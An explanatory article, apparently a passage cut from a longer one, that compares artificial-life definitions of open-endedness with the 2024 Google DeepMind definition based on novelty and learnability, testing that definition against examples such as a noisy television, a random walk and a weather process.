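# Defining open-endedness by novelty and learnability: Google DeepMind's 2024 proposal

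## What open-endedness means, and how it was defined before 2024

Open-endedness is the property of a system that keeps producing new and interesting things without end. The standard example is biological evolution, which has produced new forms of life for some four billion years and, most scientists believe, still does. The idea is studied mainly in artificial life, a field whose researchers try to recreate living and lifelike processes in software, robots and chemistry. Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, call defining and measuring open-endedness a major goal of the field and report that researchers still disagree about how to do either. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, traced the term's use for intelligent machines back to a 1969 article by A. V. Reader, who held that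 a human mind can master an endless range of tasks, and that a machine could keep up only if it too could go on learning.

Artificial life researchers want to know why simulated evolution stalls when natural evolution does not. In Tierra, which Tom Ray built in the early 1990s, small self-copying programs compete for processor time. Mutation and selection soon produce a variety of new programs, including parasites, but then new forms stop appearing. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2003), Standish observed the same in Avida, a system inspired by Tierra, and asked what such systems lack that the biosphere has. Packard, Bedau and colleagues still had no full answer in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019).

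Part of the difficulty is deciding what needs to be explained. Some researchers require only a steady supply of new organisms, while others also require the organisms or their ecosystems to grow more complex. *Open-Ended Evolution*, written by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues after a 2015 workshop in York, concluded that more than one kind of open-ended evolution is worth studying.

### Artifacts, observers and uncertainty

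*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, defined open-endedness by novelty and learnability. Its vocabulary comes from statistics and is also useful for comparing the older proposals. An artifact is one item in the sequence that a system produces, such as a design, a proof, an organism or a trained agent. An observer is anyone or anything that watches the artifacts and predicts later ones from earlier ones. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The expected loss, written E[ℓ(t,T)], is the observer's average error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts.

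Prediction errors can come from the observer's ignorance or from randomness in the system. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten, but the observer does not know this. At first she guesses and is wrong half the time. After a few hundred tosses, she predicts heads every time and is wrong one time in ten. The uncertainty she has removed is called epistemic, or reducible, and came from not knowing the coin's bias. The rest is aleatoric, or irreducible, because the toss itself is random and watching more tosses will not help her predict it better. The distinction matters for open-endedness because a purely random system can keep surprising an observer forever even though there is nothing for her to learn.

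### Counting what survives

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, tried to do without an observer's judgement and to read open-endedness off the record of what survives. They start from a system's "components", which may be genotypes or whole families of species. Each component has a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists, so the counter is simply its age. The reasoning is that selection removes harmful variants, and that long survival is therefore a sign of usefulness. Three statistics follow:

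- Diversity, D, is the number of components present at a given time.
- Mean cumulative activity is the sum of all their counters divided by D.
- New activity is the summed activity, again divided by D, of those components that have just lasted long enough for merit to be a likelier explanation than luck.

Bedau and colleagues ran a "neutral shadow" beside each simulation to distinguish adaptation from luck. The shadow copies the timing of births and deaths and the mutation rate, but it picks at random which individuals reproduce and which die. Any survival beyond what the shadow shows is evidence of adaptation. A system then has unbounded evolutionary activity if its diversity grows without limit while new activity stays above zero and mean activity stays bounded. Growth without limit here requires the highest diversity reached so far to grow at least in proportion to time.

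Bedau and colleagues applied the test to Echo, John Holland's model of agents that fight and trade for resources and mate with each other, and to two fossil databases, the larger covering 7,111 families. They found unbounded activity in the fossil record, but none in Echo at any mutation rate, interaction rate or resource tax they tried. They suspected that no artificial system then in existence would show it.

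The test turned out to be too easy. Within a year, Maley's *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* presented toy models built to pass it. In one, parasites with 32-bit genotypes spread over a grid of unchanging hosts, and a parasite did better the more of its bits matched its host's. Diversity kept growing until Maley stopped the runs. New activity also kept rising, but it was still below the shadow's level, so he had to extrapolate. A version in which the hosts also evolved passed more clearly. But Maley wrote that nobody would be satisfied with the parasite model as an open-ended system, partly because its products "would never surprise us". Taylor and colleagues record an even simpler example that Alastair Channon raised in York, in which selection favours longer strings of bits, so new adaptive traits keep appearing forever.

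Maley also found the opposite error. Where selection is strong, a useful mutation may sweep through a population and soon give way to a better one, so a counter based on age will miss it. Bedau and colleagues themselves pointed out that somebody must decide what the components are before counting starts, so the statistics cannot directly register a new kind of component. David Ackley pressed this objection in York, with the major transitions of evolution in mind, in which formerly separate organisms become parts of a larger one. A count of single cells, for example, would reflect the first animals only indirectly.

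### Complexity as a stand-in for novelty

Standish asked under what conditions an evolutionary system will continue to produce novel forms. He noted that novelty and complexity are not obviously the same, but he chose to measure complexity because few simple organisms are possible and evolution would soon run out of new ones.

The standard measure, algorithmic complexity, is the length of the shortest program that generates a given string of symbols. Random strings get the highest possible score, since nothing shorter than the string itself will reproduce it. That clashes with the ordinary sense that gibberish contains no information. Standish therefore brought in an interpreter, which sorts descriptions by what they mean:

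C(x) = lim (s→∞) [ s log₂ N − log₂ ω(s,x) ]

Here N is the number of symbols in the alphabet, and ω(s,x) is the number of descriptions, up to length s, that the interpreter treats as equivalent to x. By this measure, x is complex if only a tiny share of all possible descriptions are equivalent to it. A human reader treats all random strings as equivalent because they are all meaningless. They make up almost all possible strings, so their complexity is zero.

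The score thus depends on the interpreter. For Tierra, Standish counted two programs as equivalent if they behaved alike in paired contests with other programs, which left him with 26 distinct types. Over a run of six billion instructions, the programs grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526, but their complexity did not rise. An 80-instruction program present at the start had a complexity of about 70 instructions, while a 397-instruction program from late in the run had a complexity of only about 34. He granted that other definitions of equivalence would give different values, and that none is wrong in itself. His interpreter also never learns. It classifies programs the same way throughout a run, so nothing can become familiar to it. Standish closed by suggesting that researchers develop an observer that evolves along with the system.

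Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, took over Standish's emphasis on continual novelty and asked what a world must contain to sustain it. They proposed four necessary conditions:

1. An individual must meet some nontrivial minimal criterion before it can reproduce. On Earth, it must build and maintain a working reproductive apparatus.
2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting that criterion, as trees made giraffes possible.
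3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. The size and complexity of individuals must have no ceiling in principle.

To test such conditions, they built Chromaria, a flat world of coloured pixels. Every creature starts at the centre and has one chance to plant itself, and an evolved neural network controls its movement. It succeeds only where the colours it senses roughly match those of its own body, and only creatures that succeed may reproduce. At first, creatures can plant themselves only at the world's coloured borders. But planted bodies stay where they are, so a creature with new colours gives later creatures somewhere new to plant.

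The 2014 experiment tested one condition, the creation of new opportunities. In the control runs, Soros and Stanley made the creatures invisible to one another so that no new planting sites could arise. They ran five control runs and five normal ones in each of two worlds with differently coloured borders, and stopped each run after 50,000 reproductions. The creatures spread into new places and colours in every normal run but in none of the control runs. Soros and Stanley measured how varied the creatures' behaviour was by the variance of positions along their paths, which averaged 1,273 in the normal runs against 380 in the controls in one world, and 1,579 against 625 in the other.

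The contrast is clear, but it is evidence about one condition in one world. Observing 50,000 reproductions cannot show that the novelty would never stop. High variance indicates that creatures took many different routes, which they might do without anything new appearing late in a run. Soros and Stanley wrote of hints of open-endedness and left open whether the four conditions together are sufficient. Their conditions also presuppose reproduction, so they do not directly apply to a sequence of scientific papers or game-playing programs. Hughes and colleagues later dropped the reproduction requirement.

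In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018) define open-endedness by rising complexity. They consider deterministic systems that a computer could simulate exactly. Such a system is open-ended with respect to a complexity measure C if for every time t there is a time t′ at which its state is more complex, that is, C(M_t) < C(M_t′), where M_t is the state at time t. They motivate this definition by noting that under many measures only finitely many objects exist at any given level of complexity, so a system that never stops producing new objects must eventually produce more complex ones.

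The same argument makes the definition easy to satisfy. A program that lists every string of 0s and 1s in order of length qualifies under algorithmic complexity, although it does nothing of interest. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues therefore added a stronger version, in which complexity must keep reaching new highs without falling much in between. They combined it with measures that give random strings a low score. One of these, sophistication, is meant to measure the structure in an object and exclude its noise. They proved that, under these measures, a system with strong open-ended evolution must be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can work out in general when its complex states will occur. If they are right about what to measure, open-ended systems must be partly unpredictable. But all of this depends on the choice of C, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one measure to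 another. It also doesn't account for what an observer already knows.

### New to whom?

A separate line of work began with the observer. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, asked what makes data interesting to a learner with limited computing power. His learner stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Any regularity it finds saves space. Newton's law of gravity, for instance, replaces a long table of falling apples with a short formula and some small corrections. The fewer bits the learner needs for a piece of data, the more beautiful Schmidhuber calls that data. Interestingness is something else, the rate at which the number of bits is falling:

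I(D, O(t)) ∼ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

where B is the beauty of data D to observer O at time t. He called the fall itself compression progress. If a learner finds a pattern that cuts its record from 1,000 bits to 600, it has made 400 bits of progress. Once it has absorbed the pattern the record shrinks no further, and the data becomes boring.

Schmidhuber compared an agent in a dark room with one in front of a screen of white noise. The first sees the same thing at every moment, and its record soon compresses to almost nothing, while the second receives data that it can never compress. Both will be bored, because neither can get any better at compressing what it sees. This view differs from the usual notion of surprise in information theory, by which white noise is maximally surprising. It also differs from his own work of 1990, in which he rewarded artificial agents for prediction error and so gave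 them an incentive to keep watching the noise. From 1991 he rewarded improvement in the predictor instead.

In terms of the coin example, interest lies in the uncertainty the observer can reduce, and lasts only while the observer is reducing it. None of the evolutionary definitions contained this idea. But Schmidhuber described what attracts a curious agent at a given moment, and did not give a condition for a system to stay interesting forever.

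Sigaud and colleagues supplied a condition of that kind in 2023. They complained that machine-learning papers used the phrase "open-ended learning" freely (more than 200 did so in 2022) but hardly ever defined it, and that the few existing definitions combined many properties, such as autonomy, curiosity and abstraction. They wanted a definition based on one elementary property. In their definition, a process generates tokens over time, and a token can be anything, such as an organism, a goal or a behaviour. An observer, which may be a person or an algorithm, considers the process open-ended if, for any time t, there is a later time t′ at which it generates a token that is new to that observer. New tokens need not come at every step, but they must keep coming, so the process generates infinitely many distinct tokens.

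The definition is general enough to cover both evolution and machine learning. Its weak point is the word "new", which Sigaud and colleagues leave to the observer to judge. They recognize that this allows trivial processes to count as open-ended, and give two examples. An agent that sets itself the goal of counting to N, for ever larger N, never runs out of new goals. Neither does one that aims at speeds closer and closer to its maximum, because there is always another speed between the last one and the maximum. They propose either having observers insist on tokens that are "substantially new" or "interestingly new", or requiring new kinds of goal as well as new goals. They do not say what makes a difference substantial, and they concede that new kinds of goal can also be trivial.

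The gap also affects measurement. Nobody can watch a process for ever, so Sigaud and colleagues suggest plotting how many novel goals an agent has found and extrapolating the curve. The agent is open-ended if the curve keeps climbing, even slowly, rather than levelling off. But someone must decide which goals count as novel before the curve can be drawn.

The definition counts television static as open-ended if the observer calls a frame new whenever it differs from all earlier frames. A screen of 100 by 100 black or white dots has 2^10,000 possible frames, so he will almost certainly never see a repeat. Such a screen must eventually run out of new frames, but one whose dots can take any shade of grey need not, because there are infinitely many shades, just as there are infinitely many speeds for the agent. Yet the observer learns nothing from the static after the first few minutes. Hughes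 and colleagues say that their more exact account of "new" can exclude white noise on a television.

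## The 2024 definition and the role of the observer

In the 2024 definition, an artifact is new to an observer to the extent that she fails to predict it. Hughes and colleagues suppose that after seeing the first t artifacts, the observer can predict any later artifact X_T from a statistical model of the system. Their two conditions, novelty and learnability, both compare values of her expected loss, E[ℓ(t,T)]. An experimenter could estimate this loss by running identical copies of the system and averaging the losses, but this is impossible for life on Earth, which has run only once.

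A system is open-ended for an observer if and only if its artifacts are both novel and learnable for her.

### The two conditions

Novelty is the condition that

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)]

If the observer stops learning at any time t, then for any later artifact T, there is an artifact after T that she would find harder to predict than T.

Learnability is the condition that

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)]

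The more of the earlier artifacts the observer has seen, the better she predicts any given artifact that has not yet appeared.

A small grid of made-up losses shows both conditions at once:

| Artifacts seen so far | T = 4 | T = 5 | T = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| t = 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| t = 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The losses increase along each row, because artifacts further ahead are harder to predict from the same knowledge, and decrease down each column, because the observer predicts the same artifact from more knowledge. Every entry equals T − t, and a system that continued this pattern forever would be open-ended.

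The losses along each row of the grid rise more regularly than novelty requires. They may dip, as in 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 1, 6, as long as a higher one always follows. Learnability is stricter, because each further artifact the observer sees must improve its prediction of every later one.

Novelty also concerns an observer whose knowledge is fixed. Hughes and colleagues compare it to "potential surprise", a concept from the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who asked how surprised a person would be by an event if she still saw the world as she does today. An observer who keeps watching need not become increasingly surprised. In the grid, her loss on artifact 4 just before it appears is 1, and if the pattern continues, the same will be true of every artifact.

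Neither condition sets a minimum size for the differences. Suppose the loss is 1 − 2^−(T−t), so that a row reads 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. These losses rise along every row and fall down every column, so the system meets both conditions, even though no loss reaches 1 and the losses for artifacts far ahead are nearly equal.

### How the loss stands in for interestingness

Hughes and colleagues leave interestingness to the observer, who decides through her choice of loss which features of an artifact are worth learning about. Neither formula has a term for it. In their example, a research student follows the papers of another laboratory. She may ignore a paper's font but will study a new method that gives the best results so far, so her loss would count wrong guesses about the method but not about the font. A typographer could choose a loss that counts only the font, and so reach a different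 conclusion about whether the laboratory's work is open-ended.

The observer must choose her loss in advance, without knowledge of the system, and the loss must treat predictions and artifacts equally. Otherwise she could discard the system's artifacts, make up others that she finds novel and learnable, and declare the system open-ended. In the example, the student would be judging the laboratory by a line of research she had invented, without reading the laboratory's papers.

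### Who is watching, and for how long

Hughes and colleagues allow any observer because they want the definition to cover biological evolution and systems that exceed human abilities, and because they want to be able to ask whether a system is open-ended for anyone at all. But in AI research they give humans priority, because the aim is to produce things of value to people.

"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" illustrates the observer's role with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find the designs novel but cannot grasp the principles behind them. An aerospace engineering student finds them novel and can learn from them, so the system is open-ended for her. A superintelligent alien with vast knowledge of aerospace can understand the designs but may find nothing new in them.

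The illustration is looser than the formulas. On a strict reading, the aircraft designs may be neither novel nor learnable for either the mouse or the alien. If every design is equally unpredictable to the mouse, its losses stay level, so the designs are not novel to it either. If the alien already predicts every design perfectly, more examples cannot improve its predictions, so the designs are not learnable for it.

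Real observers also have limited time, so Hughes and colleagues give each observer a time horizon, τ, which limits the artifacts she can observe. A system is finitely open-ended with horizon τ if it is open-ended for t and T below τ, and infinitely open-ended if it remains so however large τ becomes. They put the horizon at about one month of training for AdA, a Google DeepMind agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world. If the finite definition also requires the harder artifact T′ to come before τ, no system can meet it, because nothing follows the last artifact within the horizon. Presumably they mean that harder artifacts keep coming until the horizon is near.

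An observer's limited memory can also stop a system from being open-ended. Suppose a reader goes through a fixed copy of Wikipedia in order of increasing complexity. At first the reading is open-ended, because every now and then an article is harder to predict than any before it, and earlier articles help her predict later ones since human knowledge is interlinked. But once her memory is full, she starts to forget. If she forgets what a derivative is, she will find the article on the chain rule harder to predict. A longer history then no longer guarantees a better prediction, so learnability fails.

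Someone reading about a narrow field such as elliptic curve cryptography can understand every relevant article before her memory fills up, so the articles stop being novel before they stop being learnable. Even a reader with perfect memory would eventually run out of new articles in a fixed encyclopedia. Hughes and colleagues infer that human technology remains open-ended for humans only because people can compress what they know into a form that their collective memory can hold.

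The observer may also be part of the system. For example, a person can be surprised by her own series of sudden insights, each building on the last, and learn from them. Hughes and colleagues use the term "proxy observer" for an observer whose judgements feed back into the system to improve it. A proxy observer can steer the system towards artifacts that an external observer will find novel and learnable. But the rule that the loss must be chosen in advance becomes harder to enforce, because a system that can alter its own loss could make almost any output count as novel and learnable.

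### Comparison with Soros and Stanley's conditions

Hughes and colleagues match each of the four necessary conditions from 2014 to something in their own account, though some matches are closer than others.

They relate novelty to two of the conditions: that individuals create new opportunities for one another, and that size and complexity have no ceiling. New opportunities, such as the trees for giraffes, cause novelty, while the 2024 condition describes only the result. Novelty is more closely linked to unlimited complexity. If a system can produce only finitely many different artifacts and the observer can make only finitely many different predictions, then her losses can take only finitely many values. Once the highest loss that ever occurs has been reached, no later loss can exceed it, so novelty fails. This argument doesn't necessarily apply to an observer who predicts in probabilities,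 because her losses can take infinitely many values.

The DeepMind researchers say that learnability generalizes the minimal criterion for reproduction. Both exclude some kinds of junk, but learnability depends entirely on the observer's predictions, whereas a creature in Chromaria can meet its criterion without an observer. The criterion also affects how much novelty appears. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How The Strictness Of The Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, found that evolution stagnated both when the criterion was extremely strict and when they relaxed it completely. If the criterion only filtered out junk, relaxing it should have produced more variety, even if much of it was worthless.

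Hughes and colleagues' last comparison is the weakest. They compare Soros and Stanley's requirement that individuals decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world to their own requirement that the observer cannot intervene in the system. A world in which a central program moves every creature would violate the 2014 condition even if no observer intervened. The ban on intervention does not appear in the 2024 formulas either.

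A designer can use the 2014 conditions to decide what to build into a world, while the 2024 definition gives an observer a way to judge what the world produces.

### Compression and probability

Hughes and colleagues also give a version of their definition in terms of compression. After seeing the history h_t, the observer encodes artifact X_T as a string of binary digits, whose length is |C_{h_t}(X_T)|. The conditions become:

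- Novelty: ∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : |C_{h_t}(X_T′)| > |C_{h_t}(X_T)|
- Learnability: |C_{h_t′}(X_T)| < |C_{h_t}(X_T)| whenever t < t′ < T

There is always a later artifact that takes more bits to encode, and a longer history always reduces the bits that a given artifact takes. Learnability in this form resembles Schmidhuber's compression progress, except that the observer compresses a future artifact rather than what it has already seen, as Schmidhuber's learner does.

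They only conjecture that the two versions are equivalent, under conditions they do not specify. Prediction and compression are closely related. If an observer gives an artifact a probability of one in eight, an ideal code uses three bits for it, so a loss that counts those bits links the two versions directly. But because the length of a string is a whole number, each artifact the observer sees must shorten her encoding of every later artifact by at least one bit. An observer who has seen only the first artifact therefore needs at least 998 bits to encode artifact number 1,000. The original definition implies no such minimum, because losses can fall by ever smaller fractions. The compression formulas also do not average over the system's randomness.

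For an observer who accepts an approximate copy of each artifact, Hughes and colleagues replace each number in the grid with a curve showing the fewest bits the observer needs at each level of error. They say the curves should get higher along each row and lower down each column, but leave open whether this must hold at every level of error or only on average.

They also admit that learnability is "rather strict". One irrelevant paper that does nothing to help the student predict the laboratory's later work is enough to violate it. They suggest an alternative that tolerates exceptions:

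P(ℓ(t′,T) ≥ ℓ(t,T)) < δ, whenever t < t′ < T

Here the chance that a longer history fails to reduce the loss must stay below some small number δ, which may be constant or depend on t, t′ and T.

This condition is not always easier to meet than the original, although they call it weaker. For example, experience might lead an observer of the earlier coin, which lands heads nine times in ten, to raise her forecast of heads from 80% to 90%. If the loss is the squared error of her forecast, her expected loss falls from 0.10 to 0.09, as the original condition requires. But the new forecast is worse than the old one whenever the coin lands tails, which happens one time in ten, so the alternative condition fails if δ is 0.05.

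Hughes and colleagues suggest defining novelty by requiring that the loss be unlikely to fall as T increases, which has a similar problem. The losses 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 1, 6 meet the original condition, but they fall at half of the steps. Hughes and colleagues expect several variants to be useful for different purposes, much as mathematicians use several notions of convergence.

### Can open-endedness be measured?

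One objection to a definition that depends on an observer is that it makes open-endedness subjective. Hughes and colleagues associate this worry with a 2016 paper by Stanley and Soros, and with the artificial life researchers Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham, who doubt that quantifying open-endedness is the right goal. Stepney and Hickinbotham argue that an open-ended system will eventually behave in ways the current model does not cover, and that any measure based on that model will then fail to capture it.

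Their argument draws on *Defining and simulating open-ended novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016), which classifies novelty by how much it changes an existing description of a system. A variation fits the current model, an innovation requires a change to the model, and an emergent novelty requires new concepts in which to write models. *Innovation, Variation, and Emergence in an Automata Chemistry* (Stepney and Hickinbotham, 2020) reported all three in Stringmol, a simulated chemistry whose molecules are short computer programs.

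Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, describe how such novelties arise. A Stringmol program can copy another program that it binds to, with occasional errors. Soon there are parasites, programs that others copy but that copy nothing in return. They tend to be shorter, so copying them takes less time, and they can drive the whole population to extinction. The experimenters placed the programs on a grid where each could react only with its neighbours. Of 20 runs, 12 died out and eight were still going after two million time steps.

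In one of the surviving runs, the copying programs evolved a step in which they overwrote themselves with their own code before copying a partner. This step delayed parasites by the same amount and so reduced their advantage. Later programs passed control to the partner partway through, and copied it only if it had the code to pass control back. Parasites soon acquired that code too, and the programs evolved further checks. At one point only 323 of 5,671 reactions were parasitic. With parasites rare, the defences lost their value, and parasites eventually returned.

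General statistics gave little idea of what was going on. Early in this run the programs became shorter, yet their reactions took almost as long as before. Hickinbotham and colleagues could explain this only by tracing the programs instruction by instruction.

Stepney and Hickinbotham still use measurement in their work on Stringmol. They begin with measures that suit any evolving system, then move to measures designed for the particular innovations they found, according to the *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024).

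The 2024 definition partly meets this objection because the observer revises her model as she learns, but her loss stays fixed. If she chose at the start to score only program length, she would never register the overwriting step as such. If she scored every instruction instead, a trivial change to a program might count as much as a new defence. Stepney and Hickinbotham can design a measure after seeing what has evolved, but the rule against knowledge of the system forbids the observer from doing so.

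Hughes and colleagues respond to the charge of subjectivity by arguing that whether a system is open-ended becomes an objective question once the observer is fixed. Researchers can then prove theorems about the system or run experiments on it. If the observers are people, for instance, an experimenter can test how well they predict the artifacts. This answer is fair but limited. Two researchers who disagree about a system can find out whether they disagree about the facts or have merely chosen different observers, but the answer doesn't tell them which observer to choose.

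Hughes and colleagues also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree on which systems are open-ended, though they call this an open question. The suggestion relies on Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1960. The method combines the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the data so far, giving shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but an observer might approximate it. Hughes and colleagues argue that observers will eventually agree if "reasonable" means that their predictions eventually come close to this ideal.

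This assumes that the observers share a loss as well as a method of prediction. The student and the typographer could make identical forecasts about the next paper and still disagree because they score different features. It also excludes observers with severe limits, such as the mouse and the forgetful reader of Wikipedia. Humans, the observers Hughes and colleagues prioritize, have such limits too. Agreement that comes only "eventually" may also come after any real observer's time horizon.

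Even when ideal observers agree, their verdict may not be the one researchers hope for. Given enough data from a deterministic computer simulation, a perfect Solomonoff predictor would predict the rest of the run almost without error. Later artifacts could then be harder to predict by only a vanishing amount, even if the simulation kept surprising people for centuries.

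## Which systems the definition admits

Hughes and colleagues first apply their definition to a television that shows only random noise, and conclude that the noise is learnable but not novel.

A short calculation agrees with them. Suppose the television shows one random number after another, always from the same distribution, whose variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 1. The observer does not know the mean, so she predicts every later number by averaging the t numbers she has seen. Her expected squared error is

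E[ℓ(t,T)] = 1 + 1/t

The 1 comes from the noise and the 1/t from her imperfect estimate of the mean. Her error is 1.1 after 10 numbers and 1.01 after 100, and it keeps falling as she watches, so the television is learnable. But T does not appear on the right-hand side. From any given moment, all later numbers are equally hard to predict, so the television is not novel.

The noisy television fails the definition from the start, although Hughes and colleagues write that it loses its novelty once the observer has learned the distribution. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt the definition and say that it excludes television noise as unintelligible. Under the formulas, such noise is easy to learn about and is excluded only because it lacks novelty.

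Hughes and colleagues then imagine that someone keeps switching the television to a random channel. They call this system novel but not learnable, because each channel may surprise the observer but the earlier ones do not help her predict it. However, the system is novel only if the channels become more varied over time. If the channel changes every 100 numbers and each channel's mean is drawn from the same range, all future channels are equally hard to predict, so the system is not novel either. If the range widens with every switch, there is always a channel to come that is harder to predict.

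### A random walk and a weather forecast

Some processes that few people would call creative meet both conditions. The next two examples are not in "Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence", but its formulas apply to them directly.

A walker starts at zero and moves one unit up or down at each step, depending on the toss of a fair coin. The artifacts are the walker's positions. The observer's best prediction is that the walker will stay where he is, and her expected squared error is then T − t, the number of steps in between, because the variances of independent steps add up, as Nau (2014) explains in *Notes on the random walk model*. These are exactly the losses in the earlier grid, so the random walk is infinitely open-ended. Nau also found that the daily exchange rate between the dollar and the euro from 1999 to 2009 was an almost perfect random walk, so by the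 formulas it comes close to being an open-ended system.

The other example is a town where every day is either sunny or rainy, and each day's weather matches the previous day's with probability 0.9. The observer knows this rule. She forecasts in probabilities, and her loss is the number of bits an ideal code would need for what actually happens. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, sets out the standard result that the lowest possible expected loss of this kind equals the uncertainty that remains given what the forecaster knows. For a day k days ahead, the chance that the weather matches today's is (1 + 0.8^k)/2, which gives these losses:

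| Days ahead | Chance of matching today | Expected loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.99 |

For days further ahead, the loss gets closer to 1 bit, the loss from a blind guess, but never reaches it. A later day is therefore always slightly harder to predict, so the system meets the novelty condition. It also meets the learnability condition, because the observer's forecast for any given date improves as the date gets closer. But she knew the rule from the beginning and never learns anything more about how the weather works.

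Both processes pass because distant events are harder to forecast than near ones, as in many ordinary processes. Even the switched television passes if the channel has the same small chance of changing at any moment and the observer makes the best use of what she has seen. The next few numbers will probably come from the current channel, but distant ones probably will not, so they are harder to forecast.

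Whether a system meets the definition can still depend on the observer's memory. Catt describes a process with a yearly cycle in which the latest reading predicts conditions twelve months ahead much better than conditions six months ahead. The process isn't learnable for an observer who uses only the latest reading, because her forecast for a date a year away gets worse after she waits six months. For an observer who keeps the whole record, the process meets both conditions.

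Artificial life researchers have met a similar problem. *The Importance of Open-Endedness* (2020) recounts that Arend Hintze claimed in 2019 that one of his models met all the requirements for open-ended evolution set out in several earlier publications, although the behaviour that evolved in it was underwhelming. He concluded that the field needed better definitions of complexity and diversity. The essay disputes that the model met every requirement. The random walk is harder to dispute, because its losses follow from a one-line calculation. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) raise a different objection, that a system can be novel and learnable without getting better at anything.

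### Two possible repairs

One fix is to require that losses grow without limit, so that for every t and every number B, some later artifact has an expected loss above B. This excludes the weather, whose loss never exceeds 1 bit, but still admits the random walk. For an observer whose loss has a maximum, such as a Go player who counts the share of moves she guesses wrong, it excludes every system.

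Hughes and colleagues also suggest subtracting an estimate of the irreducible uncertainty from the loss. They take the technique from *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) and offer it as a practical aid for estimating the expected loss from data. They write that, in principle, the novelty condition already disregards irreducible randomness by averaging over it. This is true of the noisy television, where the randomness adds the same amount to every loss and so cancels out when the losses are compared. But in the random walk and the weather, the irreducible part of the loss grows with distance, and averaging does not remove that growth.

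Subtracting the loss that even the best possible forecaster would incur leaves the observer with zero loss in these two cases, because no forecaster could do better than she already does. Her loss is zero for every t and T, so both the novelty and learnability conditions fail. The television's loss becomes 1/t, so it remains learnable but not novel.

The observer's losses can be the same for coin tosses as for discoveries, so the losses alone do not determine how much irreducible uncertainty to subtract. Suppose that each artifact is the walker's entire path so far, and that a coin decides each step. Each step the observer has not yet seen adds one bit to her loss, so the loss is still T − t bits. Now suppose that undiscovered facts decide the steps instead. The walker's hundredth step, for example, goes up if the hundredth conjecture on some list is true, and down if it is false. If the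 observer has no idea which conjectures are true, all her losses are the same as before. But a mathematician could in principle settle each conjecture, so this uncertainty is reducible. There is then nothing to subtract, and the system stays open-ended.

Whether uncertainty is reducible may also depend on the observer's computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. One of its examples is a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short secret number, the seed, into a long string that looks random. No efficient observer without the seed can tell the output of a strong generator from true randomness. If such a generator chose the walker's steps, an observer with the seed could predict every step, while an efficient observer without it could do essentially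 no better than chance. Anyone who subtracts irreducible uncertainty must therefore specify which observer it is irreducible for. Estimating that uncertainty also requires some knowledge of the system, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that the loss must be fixed without such knowledge.

### Whether anyone could verify novelty

No finite record can confirm or refute that a system is novel, even if an experimenter can rerun the system as often as she likes and has measured every expected loss for the first 1,000 artifacts exactly. A walker who stops for good after 1,000 steps produces the same record as one who never stops, yet only the endless walk is novel. A walker who stands still for 1,000 steps and then walks forever meets the novelty condition, because positions that are harder to predict come later, even though the expected loss never rises in the record.

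Learnability is easier to refute than novelty, because one case where a longer history fails to lower the expected loss is enough. But no finite record can confirm either property.

The time horizon τ was meant to let an observer apply the definition. As the previous section explained, no system can qualify if the harder artifact T′ must arrive before τ. If T′ may arrive after τ, a system whose novelty stops at τ still fails, because nothing harder ever follows its hardest artifact. AdA, which Hughes and colleagues call finitely open-ended, is supposed to be a system of this kind. A workable version needs a margin, such as requiring that every artifact up to number 90 has a harder successor by number 100. An experimenter could test that on a system she can rerun, but someone has to choose the margin, and the random walk and the weather would both pass.

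If the rule behind a system is known, a proof can replace the record, as it does for the random walk. Nobody knows such a rule for life on Earth. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) calls biological evolution only "effectively open-ended" on geological timescales. It bases this description on the large space of possible genotypes and phenotypes. The paper also follows Stepney and Hickinbotham's advice to study the mechanisms behind open-endedness rather than only quantify it. Understanding the mechanism would give researchers a reason to expect a rising curve to keep rising, which they cannot get from the curve alone.

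### AlphaGo, AdA and POET

Hughes and colleagues judge three AI systems to be open-ended for human observers, but only within narrow domains. Their arguments are informal and rely on published results rather than measured prediction losses.

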